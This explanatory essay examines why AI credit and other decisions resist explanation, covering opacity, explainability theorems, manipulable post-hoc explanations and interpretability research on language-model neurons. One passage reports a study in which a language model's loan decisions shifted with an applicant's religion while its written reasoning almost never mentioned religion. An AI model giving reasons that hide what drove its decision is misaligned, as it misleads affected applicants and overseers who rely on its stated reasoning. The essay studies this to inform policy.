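# Black-box AI decisions and what policymakers should do when they cannot be fully explained

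## What is a black box, and who is left uninformed?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot see or follow. Engineers used the phrase long before artificial intelligence (AI) became common. People now apply it to the computer systems that help decide who gets a loan, a welfare payment, a hospital treatment or a job, often when nobody can fully explain a decision.

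Three parties matter in such decisions: the developer, who builds the system; the deployer, who uses it to make decisions; and the affected person, whom the decision is about. A bank that writes its own lending software is both developer and deployer, while one that buys the software is only the deployer and may know much less about it. Opacity means that a particular person or body lacks knowledge of how a system works or decides.

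### One refused loan, three systems

A bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £180,000 a year and uses only 11% of their available credit, but who has had a debt collection account opened against them in the past two years. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, invented this applicant for an experiment at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. What anyone can learn about the refusal depends a good deal on the system behind it.

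Suppose the bank uses a points table that its staff drew up. A high income adds 40 points, low use of credit adds 30, a recent debt collection account subtracts 50, and an applicant needs 50 to pass. Our applicant has all three and scores 20. Anyone with the table can redo the sum and see that the score would have been 70 without the debt collection account. The applicant may never see the table, and it does not show why the penalty is 50 rather than 30. But someone at the bank chose that number, and the applicant's lawyer could in principle ask them why.

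Now the bank replaces the table with a classifier, a program that uses patterns from past loans to sort cases into categories (here, likely and unlikely to repay). It returns a risk score of 0.794, which staff know is high. The bank can still check what data went in, count how often applicants with similar scores defaulted, and rerun the application without the debt collection account to see whether the score falls. But it cannot read a reason from the score, which may come from millions of small calculations that mix together income, debt and everything else on the form. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that even someone who knows every number inside such a system would find it almost impossible to follow how it turns an input into an output.

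The bank could instead give the application to a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, and ask for a decision with reasons. The applicant could then get a fluent paragraph of explanation. Researchers call the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer its chain of thought, and it can leave out something that changed the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in a single attribute. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rejected one version and approved the other. In its written reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one case and as outweighed by creditworthiness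 in the other, and it never cited religion.

Across 2,500 applications, that model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The effect is small, the models date from 2025, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that their edits to an application may sometimes change more than the attribute they meant to test. Still, the result suggests that a system can write out its reasons and remain a black box. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed, and an applicant can't tell whether a clear, relevant explanation is faithful just by reading it.

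### Why a learned model has no written reasons

A model is a program whose behaviour depends largely on numbers learned from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote by hand. These numbers are called parameters, and the process of setting them is called training.

To train a neural network, the kind of model behind today's language models and many classifiers, on credit data, a developer typically starts by gathering records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. The model's parameters start at arbitrary values, so its first predictions are little better than guesses. A training procedure compares each prediction with what the borrower did, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of corrections, the predictions become useful, and the developer stops adjusting the parameters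 and puts the model to use.

As Zednik points out, developers choose the general design, the learning procedure and the data, but they do not normally choose the final values of the parameters, so there is no record of reasons for those values. A person set the 50-point penalty in the points table because they thought debt collection mattered that much, whereas a parameter in a neural network might be 0.0312 because that value helped to reduce the error on old loans. Examining the parameter doesn't help much either, since what a network has learned is often spread across many parameters.

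But a model that learns from data is not necessarily a black box. The model in the FCA experiment was a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests such as whether income exceeds £50,000. The researchers trained it on real credit files to predict who would miss a payment in the next twelve months. It is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its working directly. For our applicant, the tree applies only one test, for debt collection accounts, and never reaches the £180,000 income. By the researchers' predictions, this refusal was a mistake. An interpretable model can still be wrong, but a person can see exactly where it went wrong.

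### Burrell's three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results: secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale and form of the computation. The distinction is useful because each reason has a different remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest reason an algorithm can be a black box. When the pandemic stopped school exams in the UK, the government used an algorithm to produce grades, and it lowered many thousands of the grades teachers had predicted. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy, describes what emerged when the algorithm was published. It gave most weight to matching each school's past grades, which penalised the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. It also left out small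 classes, so affluent private schools escaped the downgrading. People could have understood all of this, but nobody had told the pupils. Had the government stated beforehand that it aimed to prevent grade inflation, statisticians might have warned of the consequences. Companies keep similar details private as trade secrets.

Readers may fail to understand a system because they lack training. If the bank sent our applicant its source code, the applicant would probably understand no more than before, while a competent programmer might follow it in an afternoon. Education helps, as does an expert who can translate, but publishing more material may not. Almada (2023), in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that releasing source code may add little or no understanding.

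The scale and form of the computation would remain a source of opacity even with full disclosure and an expert reader. One of Burrell's examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining why a mark is an 8 would mention its two loops. The network instead combines pixel values in ways that reduce errors, without breaking the task into loops and strokes, and those combinations need not match any idea a person has. Researchers can recover part of what such a network does, but mathematical limits restrict how closely a short account can match a complex model. People willing to spend the money and effort can remove secrecy and lack of training, but they may not be able to remove the opacity that comes from the computation itself.

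The phrase "black box" tends to blur the difference between what is technically hard to explain and what a firm chooses not to disclose. Almada observes that the metaphor leads regulators to emphasise the technical causes of opacity. This benefits firms that would rather not publish their test results, because they can cite the difficulty of explaining neural networks even though it does not prevent them from publishing those results.

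### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and accountability

Policy documents often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. A bank can supply one without the others.

Transparency is disclosure of facts about a system, such as its data, design, tests and use. A bank is transparent when it publishes which records it trained its classifier on and how often the classifier is wrong. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, so the decision tree is interpretable even if the bank never discloses it. An explanation is an account, simpler than the model, of why the model gave an output or how it behaves in general. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to justify a decision, correct it and bear the consequences, and a bank can have this duty even for a decision it cannot explain. For example, a named lending officer may be required to review our applicant's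 complaint, and the bank to pay for any error.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision, which leaves the model unchanged. The bank might use such a method to estimate how much each item on the form raised or lowered the classifier's score. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision, such as "without the debt collection account, we would have approved the loan." It can be true and useful without revealing anything about how the model works internally.

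It also matters whether an explanation covers one decision or the whole model. "The model considers income and credit limits" is a fair description of the FCA decision tree in general, but it would mislead our applicant, because the tree decided that case without using income. Conversely, "We refused you because of a debt collection account" may be correct for one person without revealing that the bank's model treats thousands of others unfairly.

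*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that there is no agreed definition of explainability, even among regulators. Much of the disagreement is about who the explanation is for. US agencies define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. For the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it is whether the people affected can understand how the outcome came about. For the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, it is how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.

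### What each audience needs to know

When Christopher Woolard, then a senior FCA official, announced a project on AI in consumer finance, he asked whether a refusal must be explainable to an informed expert, to the firm's chief executive or to the consumer, the trade news site Finextra reported.

Philosophers would say that Woolard's observation is about opacity itself. Zednik builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. What counts as relevant depends on the person's job. An engineer repairing a credit model needs to know the variables inside it, while a bank teller needs to know that the date of birth is entered with the year first. Neither fact would help the other person much, so the same model can be a black box to one of them and clear to the other.

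People affected by a decision mostly need to know what counted against them, whether the data were right, what they could change, and how to challenge the result. More detail does not reliably help. Belton and colleagues showed 8,860 UK adults hypothetical credit decisions and asked them to spot the wrong ones. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, but not how it used them. Another saw the factors it used, their importance and the exact decision rule. When the algorithm had wrongly refused our £180,000 earner, 77% of the first group challenged the decision, compared with about 59% of the group that saw the rule. When it had ignored an income of £280,000, the figures were 51% and about 31%. Yet those who saw the rule were slightly more confident that they could challenge a bad decision.

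Belton and colleagues suggest that people shown a rule may check whether the bank followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible, or that the extra information makes the error harder to notice. The experiment used invented applicants and a simplified algorithm, so it can't establish how real borrowers would react to a refusal. But it gives reason to doubt that a fuller explanation protects people better.

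The deployer needs to know what a score means, which kinds of applicant the model handles badly, and when staff should overrule it. Many deployers seem not to know. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey of regulated firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they knew those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. About 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported. In an earlier round with 118 firms, nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of what they were deploying, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

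A regulator cares more about the pattern of decisions than about our applicant. In Zednik's example, an examiner must find out whether a credit model has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk. A single refusal letter cannot reveal this, so the examiner needs results across many applicants, along with facts about the data and the tests. Zednik adds that examiners, like applicants, often find it more useful to know about the world outside the model, such as which groups its risk scores correlate with, than about its internal workings.

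A court gets involved late and usually has one dispute to settle. It must establish which version of the model the bank was using on the day of the decision, what data the model received, what the staff did with the score, and whether the result would have been different without some unlawful factor. It also needs reasons to believe any explanation it hears, since the other side will challenge it.

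One document rarely serves all four. A letter short enough for the applicant leaves out the pattern the regulator is looking for, while an applicant would struggle to find the one line they could act on in a technical file detailed enough for the regulator. Unless the bank kept records of individual decisions, a judge can't learn from either document what happened on the day of the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance in which international insurance supervisors accept this and ask for fuller technical information for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders.

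### Unavoidable gaps and withheld information

When any of these audiences asks a question and gets no answer, the cause may be an unavoidable gap, meaning information about the model that nobody, including its developer, can currently supply. Otherwise, the cause is withheld information, which someone has or could easily produce but does not disclose.

The words "at present" matter because better methods can make an unanswerable question answerable. Humphreys has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for what a person cannot know at all, but Zednik notes that even this is a practical limit, which depends on time, money and computing power. The words "could easily produce" matter because a bank may not have looked for the answer. Suppose our applicant asks whether mentioning a religion changes the bank's decisions, and the bank truthfully replies that it has never checked. Arcuschin and colleagues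 answered that question for seven models by changing applications and counting the decisions, without looking inside any of the models. A bank that could run the same test but leaves the question unanswered is withholding information. However, nobody, including Anthropic, can yet give a complete account of how one model's parameters produced the 3.7-point difference.

A legislature can order a firm to disclose withheld information, though it may have good reasons not to. When nobody has the information, an order can't produce it, and the legislature faces an evidence dilemma, in which it must either act before the evidence on a risk is in or wait and risk acting too late. Almada argues that disclosure has to come first in any case, because explanations are easier to manipulate when outsiders know little about how a firm built and used its system. When a bank tells our applicant that "the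 system is a black box", current science may be unable to explain the system, or the bank may never have asked its supplier for the test results.

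## Why can a complex model not be fully explained?

Suppose the bank discloses everything about its classifier, including every parameter, and has good engineers try to explain how the classifier decides. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several theorems about how far such an effort can get. Some cover short explanations of a whole model, and others cover explanations of a single decision. All of them rest on assumptions that a real model may not meet.

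### Counting the possible explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second, simpler function meant to reproduce the model's answers, and measures its simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes the function. A rule that approves every applicant has very low complexity, while a rule whose answers follow no pattern has high complexity because no program for it can be much shorter than a list of all the answers.

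Rao then fixes a budget of k bits and defines the least error that any explanation within the budget can reach:

ε(k) = the lowest E(f, g) among all explanations g with K(g) ≤ k

Here f is the model, g is the explanation, K(g) is the explanation's complexity, and E(f, g) is the difference between their outputs. Rao measures this difference either on average or in the worst case. Raising the complexity limit k never increases the smallest possible error. That error reaches zero once k equals the complexity of the model, since the model can then serve as its own explanation.

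Short explanations cannot exactly describe every model, because there are far more possible models than short explanations. Suppose a lender records 20 yes/no features of each applicant, such as whether they own a home. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of answers. A decision rule assigns a yes or a no to each combination, so there are 2^(2^20) possible rules, a number with 315,653 digits. If an explanation can be at most 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, there are fewer than 2^1001 possible explanations, a number with 302 digits. Each explanation describes at most one rule, so almost none of the possible rules has an exact explanation that short.

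Tolerating some error helps less than one might expect. Rao proves that if a rule is picked at random, every short explanation of it will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the applicants, while a coin toss would be wrong for about half. Any one explanation agrees with a random rule on about half the applicants. With 20 features, the chance that it agrees on three quarters or more is at most e^(−131,072), so there is almost certainly no explanation within the budget that does this well. Rao states this result for explanations nearly as long as the full list of answers, which is too strong, because a program that listed three quarters of the answers could keep its errors to an eighth. But the argument works up to about 189,000 bits, far above the budget of 1,000.

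Rao's complexity gap theorem applies to any model, random or not. It states that an explanation that is simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant must give a different answer on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model. This is impossible because that program is shorter than the shortest one that computes the model.

Rao derives a "regulatory impossibility" theorem from this: no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible error in those explanations. Rao treats the limit of human understanding as a maximum number of bits, which unrestricted models will eventually exceed. A regulator would then have to cap model complexity, accept some error and set standards for it, or stop requiring explanations that people can follow.

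### Does the argument reach trained models?

The count covers every possible rule, and under almost all of them, two applicants who differ in one minor feature have unrelated outcomes. A bank could not learn such a rule from past loans, because those loans would not help it predict new ones. A classifier that predicts repayment at all has picked up regularities, which make a shorter description possible. A model's number of parameters also limits its complexity. A network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each needs about 32,000 bits plus a description of its design, while a typical random rule for our 20 features needs about a million bits.

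So the count does not establish that any particular bank's classifier lacks a short explanation. The bank cannot settle the question by computing the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity either, because no general procedure for doing so exists. An engineer can prove that a short, accurate explanation exists by finding one, but a failed search does not rule one out.

Length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A program could number the possible applicants and approve each one whose matching digit of pi is even. It would be very short, but nobody could predict its decisions without calculating the digits, or see any reason in them. A list of 5,000 postcodes with a surcharge for each takes far more than 1,000 bits, but any clerk can look up a surcharge in it. Rao lists finding better measures of human understanding as an open problem.

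The complexity gap theorem is compatible with very good explanations, too. It guarantees only one wrong answer, which might concern a combination of features that no living person has. The regulatory theorem has the same weakness, because its proof shows only that the largest error in any single case is at least the smallest possible change to one answer. For a score with four decimal places, this minimum may be only 0.0001, and it need not grow as the model becomes more complex. The proof therefore does not support Rao's claim that the error stops being negligible as models outgrow human understanding.

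Whether a small error matters depends on which inputs it affects. An explanation that is wrong for 1% of our possible applicants is wrong for about 10,500 of them. If those applicants have nothing in common, a regulator looking for discrimination can probably ignore the errors. If they all come from abroad, the explanation has failed on exactly what the regulator was investigating. This fits Rao's practical advice that a regulator who demands explanations should specify how much error is tolerable, for what purpose and for which inputs. A regulator who demands "full" explainability with no stated tolerance is asking for something impossible when a model is too complex to follow directly.

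### What an explanation of one decision rules out

Our applicant needs an explanation of one decision, not of how the model would treat a million possible applicants. Explaining one decision looks easier than explaining the whole model, and in Rao's framework it is never harder, because the explanation has to match the model only for similar cases. Researchers call such explanations local, and the bank could produce one with any of several standard post-hoc methods.

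People use local explanations to draw conclusions about other cases. A loan applicant who hears that a low income counted against them will assume that a higher one would help. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such conclusions are safe for tabular data, such as the entries on a loan form.

The applicant starts with the set of all models they consider possible. If they know only that the bank uses a decision tree, this set contains every decision tree. The bank reports the applicant's score, and the applicant crosses out every model that would have given a different one. The remaining models form the set P, for prediction. The bank then supplies an explanation, and the applicant also crosses out every model for which it would be false. The models still left form the set Q.

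Crossing out a few models is not enough to make an explanation informative. Take a random sample S of other people, and list every combination of scores that the models in P could give them. Then make the same list for Q. The explanation is informative if there is a real chance of drawing a sample for which Q's list is shorter. In symbols,

Pr(Q|S ⊊ P|S) > 0

where P|S and Q|S are the two lists. If the lists are the same for practically every sample, whatever its size, the explanation is uninformative. The applicant then knows no more about how the bank would treat anyone else than they did from the score alone.

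This test is easy in one respect, because an explanation passes even if it establishes how the model behaves only in a tiny region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues regard passing as necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. A faithful explanation can still fail the test. If the bank explains a score of 0.794 by repeating that the score is 0.794, it has correctly reported what the model computed, but the explanation fails because Q is identical to P.

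### Gradients, SHAP and anchors

A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes slightly, for instance 0.02 per €1,000 of income. If the applicant knows that the score is a straight-line function of the features, the score and the gradient together determine the whole model. But as Günther and colleagues show, the gradient becomes uninformative if the line may have wiggles, however small. A wiggle can produce any slope at one exact point while leaving the score almost unchanged everywhere. The gradient is also uninformative for smooth functions in general, even if it can't exceed a fixed size. It becomes informative again if there is also a limit on how quickly it can change, because the slope at one point then constrains the slopes nearby.

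SHAP, a widely used method, divides a score among the features. It borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among the players:

Φⱼ(x) = Σ ( |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(J ∪ {j}, x) − v(J, x) )

Φⱼ is the share of feature j for applicant x. The sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j, |J| is the number of features in J, and d is the total number of features. The term v(J, x) is the average score when the features in J keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from the population. The last bracket is the change in the average score when feature j also takes the applicant's value. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is an average over every possible order of filling in the features.

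In our bank's points table, for example, a recent debt collection account subtracts 50 points. If 10% of applicants have one, it lowers the average score by 5 points, so SHAP gives our applicant −45 for it. If half of all applicants get the 40 points for a high income and half get the 30 points for low use of credit, our applicant's shares for those are +20 and +15. The three shares add up to −10, which is the difference between our applicant's 20 points and the average of 30.

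SHAP works well here because the table is so simple, but it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even in models that simply add up one such tree per feature. Günther and colleagues show that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. When features are continuous, like income measured with perfect precision, a random sample will practically never include such a case. A deep enough tree can therefore give the people in the sample any scores at all, then compensate elsewhere to keep the average the same, without changing the applicant's SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows a maximum depth for the trees.

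Correlated features cause a further difficulty because SHAP mixes the applicant's values with other people's. Its results can therefore depend on scores for combinations that never occur, such as a high salary with no income tax. Günther and colleagues give an example with two features that always match, in which SHAP is uninformative even though the model is just a grid of constant scores.

An anchor is a simple rule that covers the applicant, such as "income under €30,000 and a recent debt collection account". Its precision is the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. For decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative only if its precision is exactly 100%, because the recipient then knows the decision for everyone the rule covers. If the recipient knows the tree's maximum depth, anchors of any precision are informative.

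An anchor with a precision of 95% can be useful even if it is "uninformative" as Günther and colleagues define the term. Someone who meets its conditions has good reason to expect a refusal, and a debt adviser could use that. But the adviser can't rule out approval for any particular client, who may belong to the other 5%. Günther and colleagues count only what a recipient can exclude with certainty, and leave conclusions that are merely very probable to future research. They prove that any finite number of uninformative explanations remains uninformative in this sense (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap), but a regulator with 10,000 of them could still have a basis for a good guess.

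### An applicant who needs €35,000

Günther and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong counterfactual explanations. A weak counterfactual is any case that gets the opposite decision. A strong counterfactual is the nearest such case, measured across all the features together.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant and tells them that with an income of €35,000, and everything else the same, they would have scored 0.2 above the cutoff. This is a weak counterfactual because it is true only of that exact income. If nothing limits how fast the score can change, the model could approve people at €35,000 and turn them down at €35,001. The applicant could find a job that pays €36,000, apply again, and be refused a second time, even though the bank's statement was true.

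Now suppose the bank also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per €1,000 of income. At €36,000 the applicant must score at least 0.1 above the cutoff, so a refusal is impossible. The margin of 0.2 covers a change of €2,000 in either direction, so every income between €33,000 and €37,000 is safe. At €38,000 a refusal is possible again. The applicant needs both the limit and the margin. If the bank disclosed only the limit, the score at €35,000 might be just 0.001 above the cutoff, and the applicant could count on approval only within €10 of that income.

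Weak counterfactuals are provably uninformative for trees of unlimited depth and for continuous or smooth functions in general. They become informative for trees with a known maximum depth, and for functions with a known limit on how fast the score changes, provided the bank also reports the score of the counterfactual case.

Strong counterfactuals, which identify the nearest case that would receive a different decision, are informative even for complex models. If the nearest approval is a certain distance from a rejected applicant's case, the model rejects every case closer than that. The applicant learns which changes are too small, but not that every larger change will work.

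Banks can rarely offer this guarantee, because the usual software looks for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest. It is easier to search one feature at a time, for example for the smallest rise in income that would change the decision. But Günther and colleagues find that the result is again uninformative for complex models, because it determines decisions only for people who differ from the applicant in a single feature, and a random sample will almost never include such a person. "Informative" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday usage, since an applicant who plans to change only their income would still learn that a smaller rise is not enough.

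### Feature attributions and guesswork

Many applicants want to know specifically whether raising a feature would raise or lower their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether methods like SHAP, which give each feature a number, can answer this question. Their results cover methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and an average or reference score, as they did for the points table. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the applicant.

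A positive number for income does not necessarily mean that more income would help, even in a simple model. Suppose the score depends only on income, rising up to €60,000 and then falling slightly. An applicant who earns €70,000 may still score well above average, so income gets a positive number, although earning more would lower the score. The number is based on a comparison with people whose incomes are very different, so the applicant cannot rely on it to predict the effect of a small change in their own income.

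For classes of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the numbers is guaranteed to beat guessing. Suppose someone uses them to judge whether the score rises or falls with income. Let a be the success rate they can guarantee for models in which it rises, and b the rate for models in which it falls. Then

a + b ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof constructs pairs of models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but have exactly the same attribution.

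Such pairs might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In one family of simple curves, attributions pointed in the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested how well each method predicted the effect of changing one feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and related methods that use only the model's behavior near the case in question did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method performed close to guessing. These were mostly small networks, but the results suggest that the failures are not limited to rare cases.

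The mistake can have consequences outside banking. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero attributions as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. That inference is not valid in general, because a feature with zero attribution can still affect the model's output.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

The bank may also not want to explain its decision fully, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. When engineers debug their own model, or a company develops a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it, everyone benefits from the most revealing explanation. But when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination, the explanation can be used as evidence against the bank, so the bank has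 an incentive to give one that nobody can contest.

It can do this without lying, since post-hoc methods leave many choices open. Our applicant's debt collection account got a SHAP value of −45 because the bank compared the applicant with all applicants. If the bank instead used only people it had refused before, 80% of whom had such an account, the average deduction would be 40 points and our applicant's value would shrink to −10. Both values are correct. Counterfactual explanations also give the bank a choice. If the model would have approved our applicant either without the debt collection account or with a different postcode, a bank that fears a discrimination claim can mention only the account.

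Bordt and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot detect such choices and that testing the explanations helps little. An examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to check more could test the model's decisions directly and would not need the explanation. They conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the bank any discretion must ban black boxes for that use.

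This argument concerns lenders' incentives and opportunities, and it does not show how often lenders act on them. Some lenders have reasons to explain themselves well, such as wanting creditworthy customers to come back. But the choice of comparison group alone can change an explanation a great deal, and an applicant who receives a single number cannot tell which group the bank used. Bordt and von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with Günther on the theorems about informative explanations, which also apply to honest banks.

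### What the theorems leave open

A bank can choose a model from a restricted class, such as trees of limited depth, though this may reduce accuracy. Telling applicants about the restriction is essential because, in the framework of Günther and colleagues, how informative an explanation is depends on which models the recipient can rule out. If the bank's tree has only four levels but the applicant doesn't know that, an explanation may be uninformative even though the model is simple. This gap is avoidable, because the bank is withholding a fact it could state in one sentence.

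For a more complex model, the bank can attach a guarantee to its explanation, such as the limit of 0.1 per €1,000. Günther and colleagues show that gradients also become informative if the bank states a distance within which the gradient changes only slowly. The guarantee has to be true, and establishing this may be difficult for an existing neural network, although researchers have trained networks with a built-in limit on the rate of change. The guarantee also has to be tight enough to be useful. If the score could change by 10 per €1,000, a margin of 0.2 would protect the applicant for only €20 either way.

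A less detailed explanation can be sound where a more detailed one is not. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, giving each feature its own number fails even for some extremely simple functions. It also gives a positive result for numbers that cover groups of features. A bank might be able to say reliably how much an applicant's debts counted in total, without dividing that total among card balances, missed payments and collection accounts.

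The bank can also answer a precise question by running the model many times, such as whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the score by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models in which this happens, with no false alarms, as long as there is a known limit on how fast the score can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits narrow questions better than broad ones. It also requires access to the model, which the applicant does not have.

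These remedies suit models that work on a fixed list of features. A language model may instead receive a whole letter from the applicant, and it is not clear what should count as a feature in a letter. Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future research.

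## How much do researchers understand of today's large language models?

Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts inside a language model compute, rather than explaining its decisions feature by feature. They can now describe many of those parts, but in late 2026 they disagreed sharply about how much of the model this lets them understand.

### Neurons and superposition

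A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Dozens of layers update this list in turn, and the model converts the final version into a score for every token that could come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Many of the updates come from neurons. A neuron is a small calculation that reads the current list and produces one number, its activation. It then adds this to the list:

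a × w

Here a is the activation, which depends on the text, and w is a set of numbers that stays fixed after training. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is far from zero. Activations can be positive or negative, so each neuron has two poles, which may have different functions. Other components, called attention heads, carry information from one token to another.

Early findings suggested that not every neuron stands for one recognisable thing, such as debt. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with its own combination of neurons and reuses the same neurons in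 many combinations.

Two neurons can represent three concepts this way if "mortgage" sets their activations to (1, 0), "football" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "Korean" to (−0.5, −0.87). As long as only one concept comes up at a time, later layers can distinguish the three from the pair of activations. But someone who watches only the first neuron sees −0.5 for both football and Korean, and concludes that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

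If real networks work like this, researchers have to separate the combined features before they can study them. They usually train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of features with only a few active at once. The drawback is that they then study an approximation of the original model.

### Testing a guess about a neuron

To find out what a neuron does, researchers typically run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that make the neuron fire most strongly. A person or another AI model reads these passages and writes a description, such as "mentions of Colorado". Researchers need to test the description because it can sound right and still be wrong.

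*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports several such tests from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. It is a mixture of experts, which means it sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons.

Researchers gave a judge model a description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier. For example, text about Colorado is easier to tell apart from random text than from text about Utah. A harder test required predicting the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this reduced the damage that switching the neuron off did to the model's predictions.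 For strong activations, it repaired 73% of the damage that any substitute could have repaired. AI agents also used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Weak activations are harder to describe, but they also seem to matter less. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert groups, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. That figure is an average over many tokens, most of them routine, so weak activations could still matter for an unusual loan application. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons serve several unrelated functions even when they fire strongly.

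### The dispute over "clean" networks

A month earlier, their colleague Cammarata had argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. The neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its design but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

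Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things developed gradually, with each new thing related to an earlier one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might see no connection between the things it detects, although each step was reasonable.

In Qwen3-32B, another downloadable language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also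 responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against reading much into a single score.

Other researchers have found support for part of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported in January that researchers can trace a model's computation through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire.

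One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. Across their samples, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could never contribute two unrelated concepts at once and still serve different functions on different occasions.

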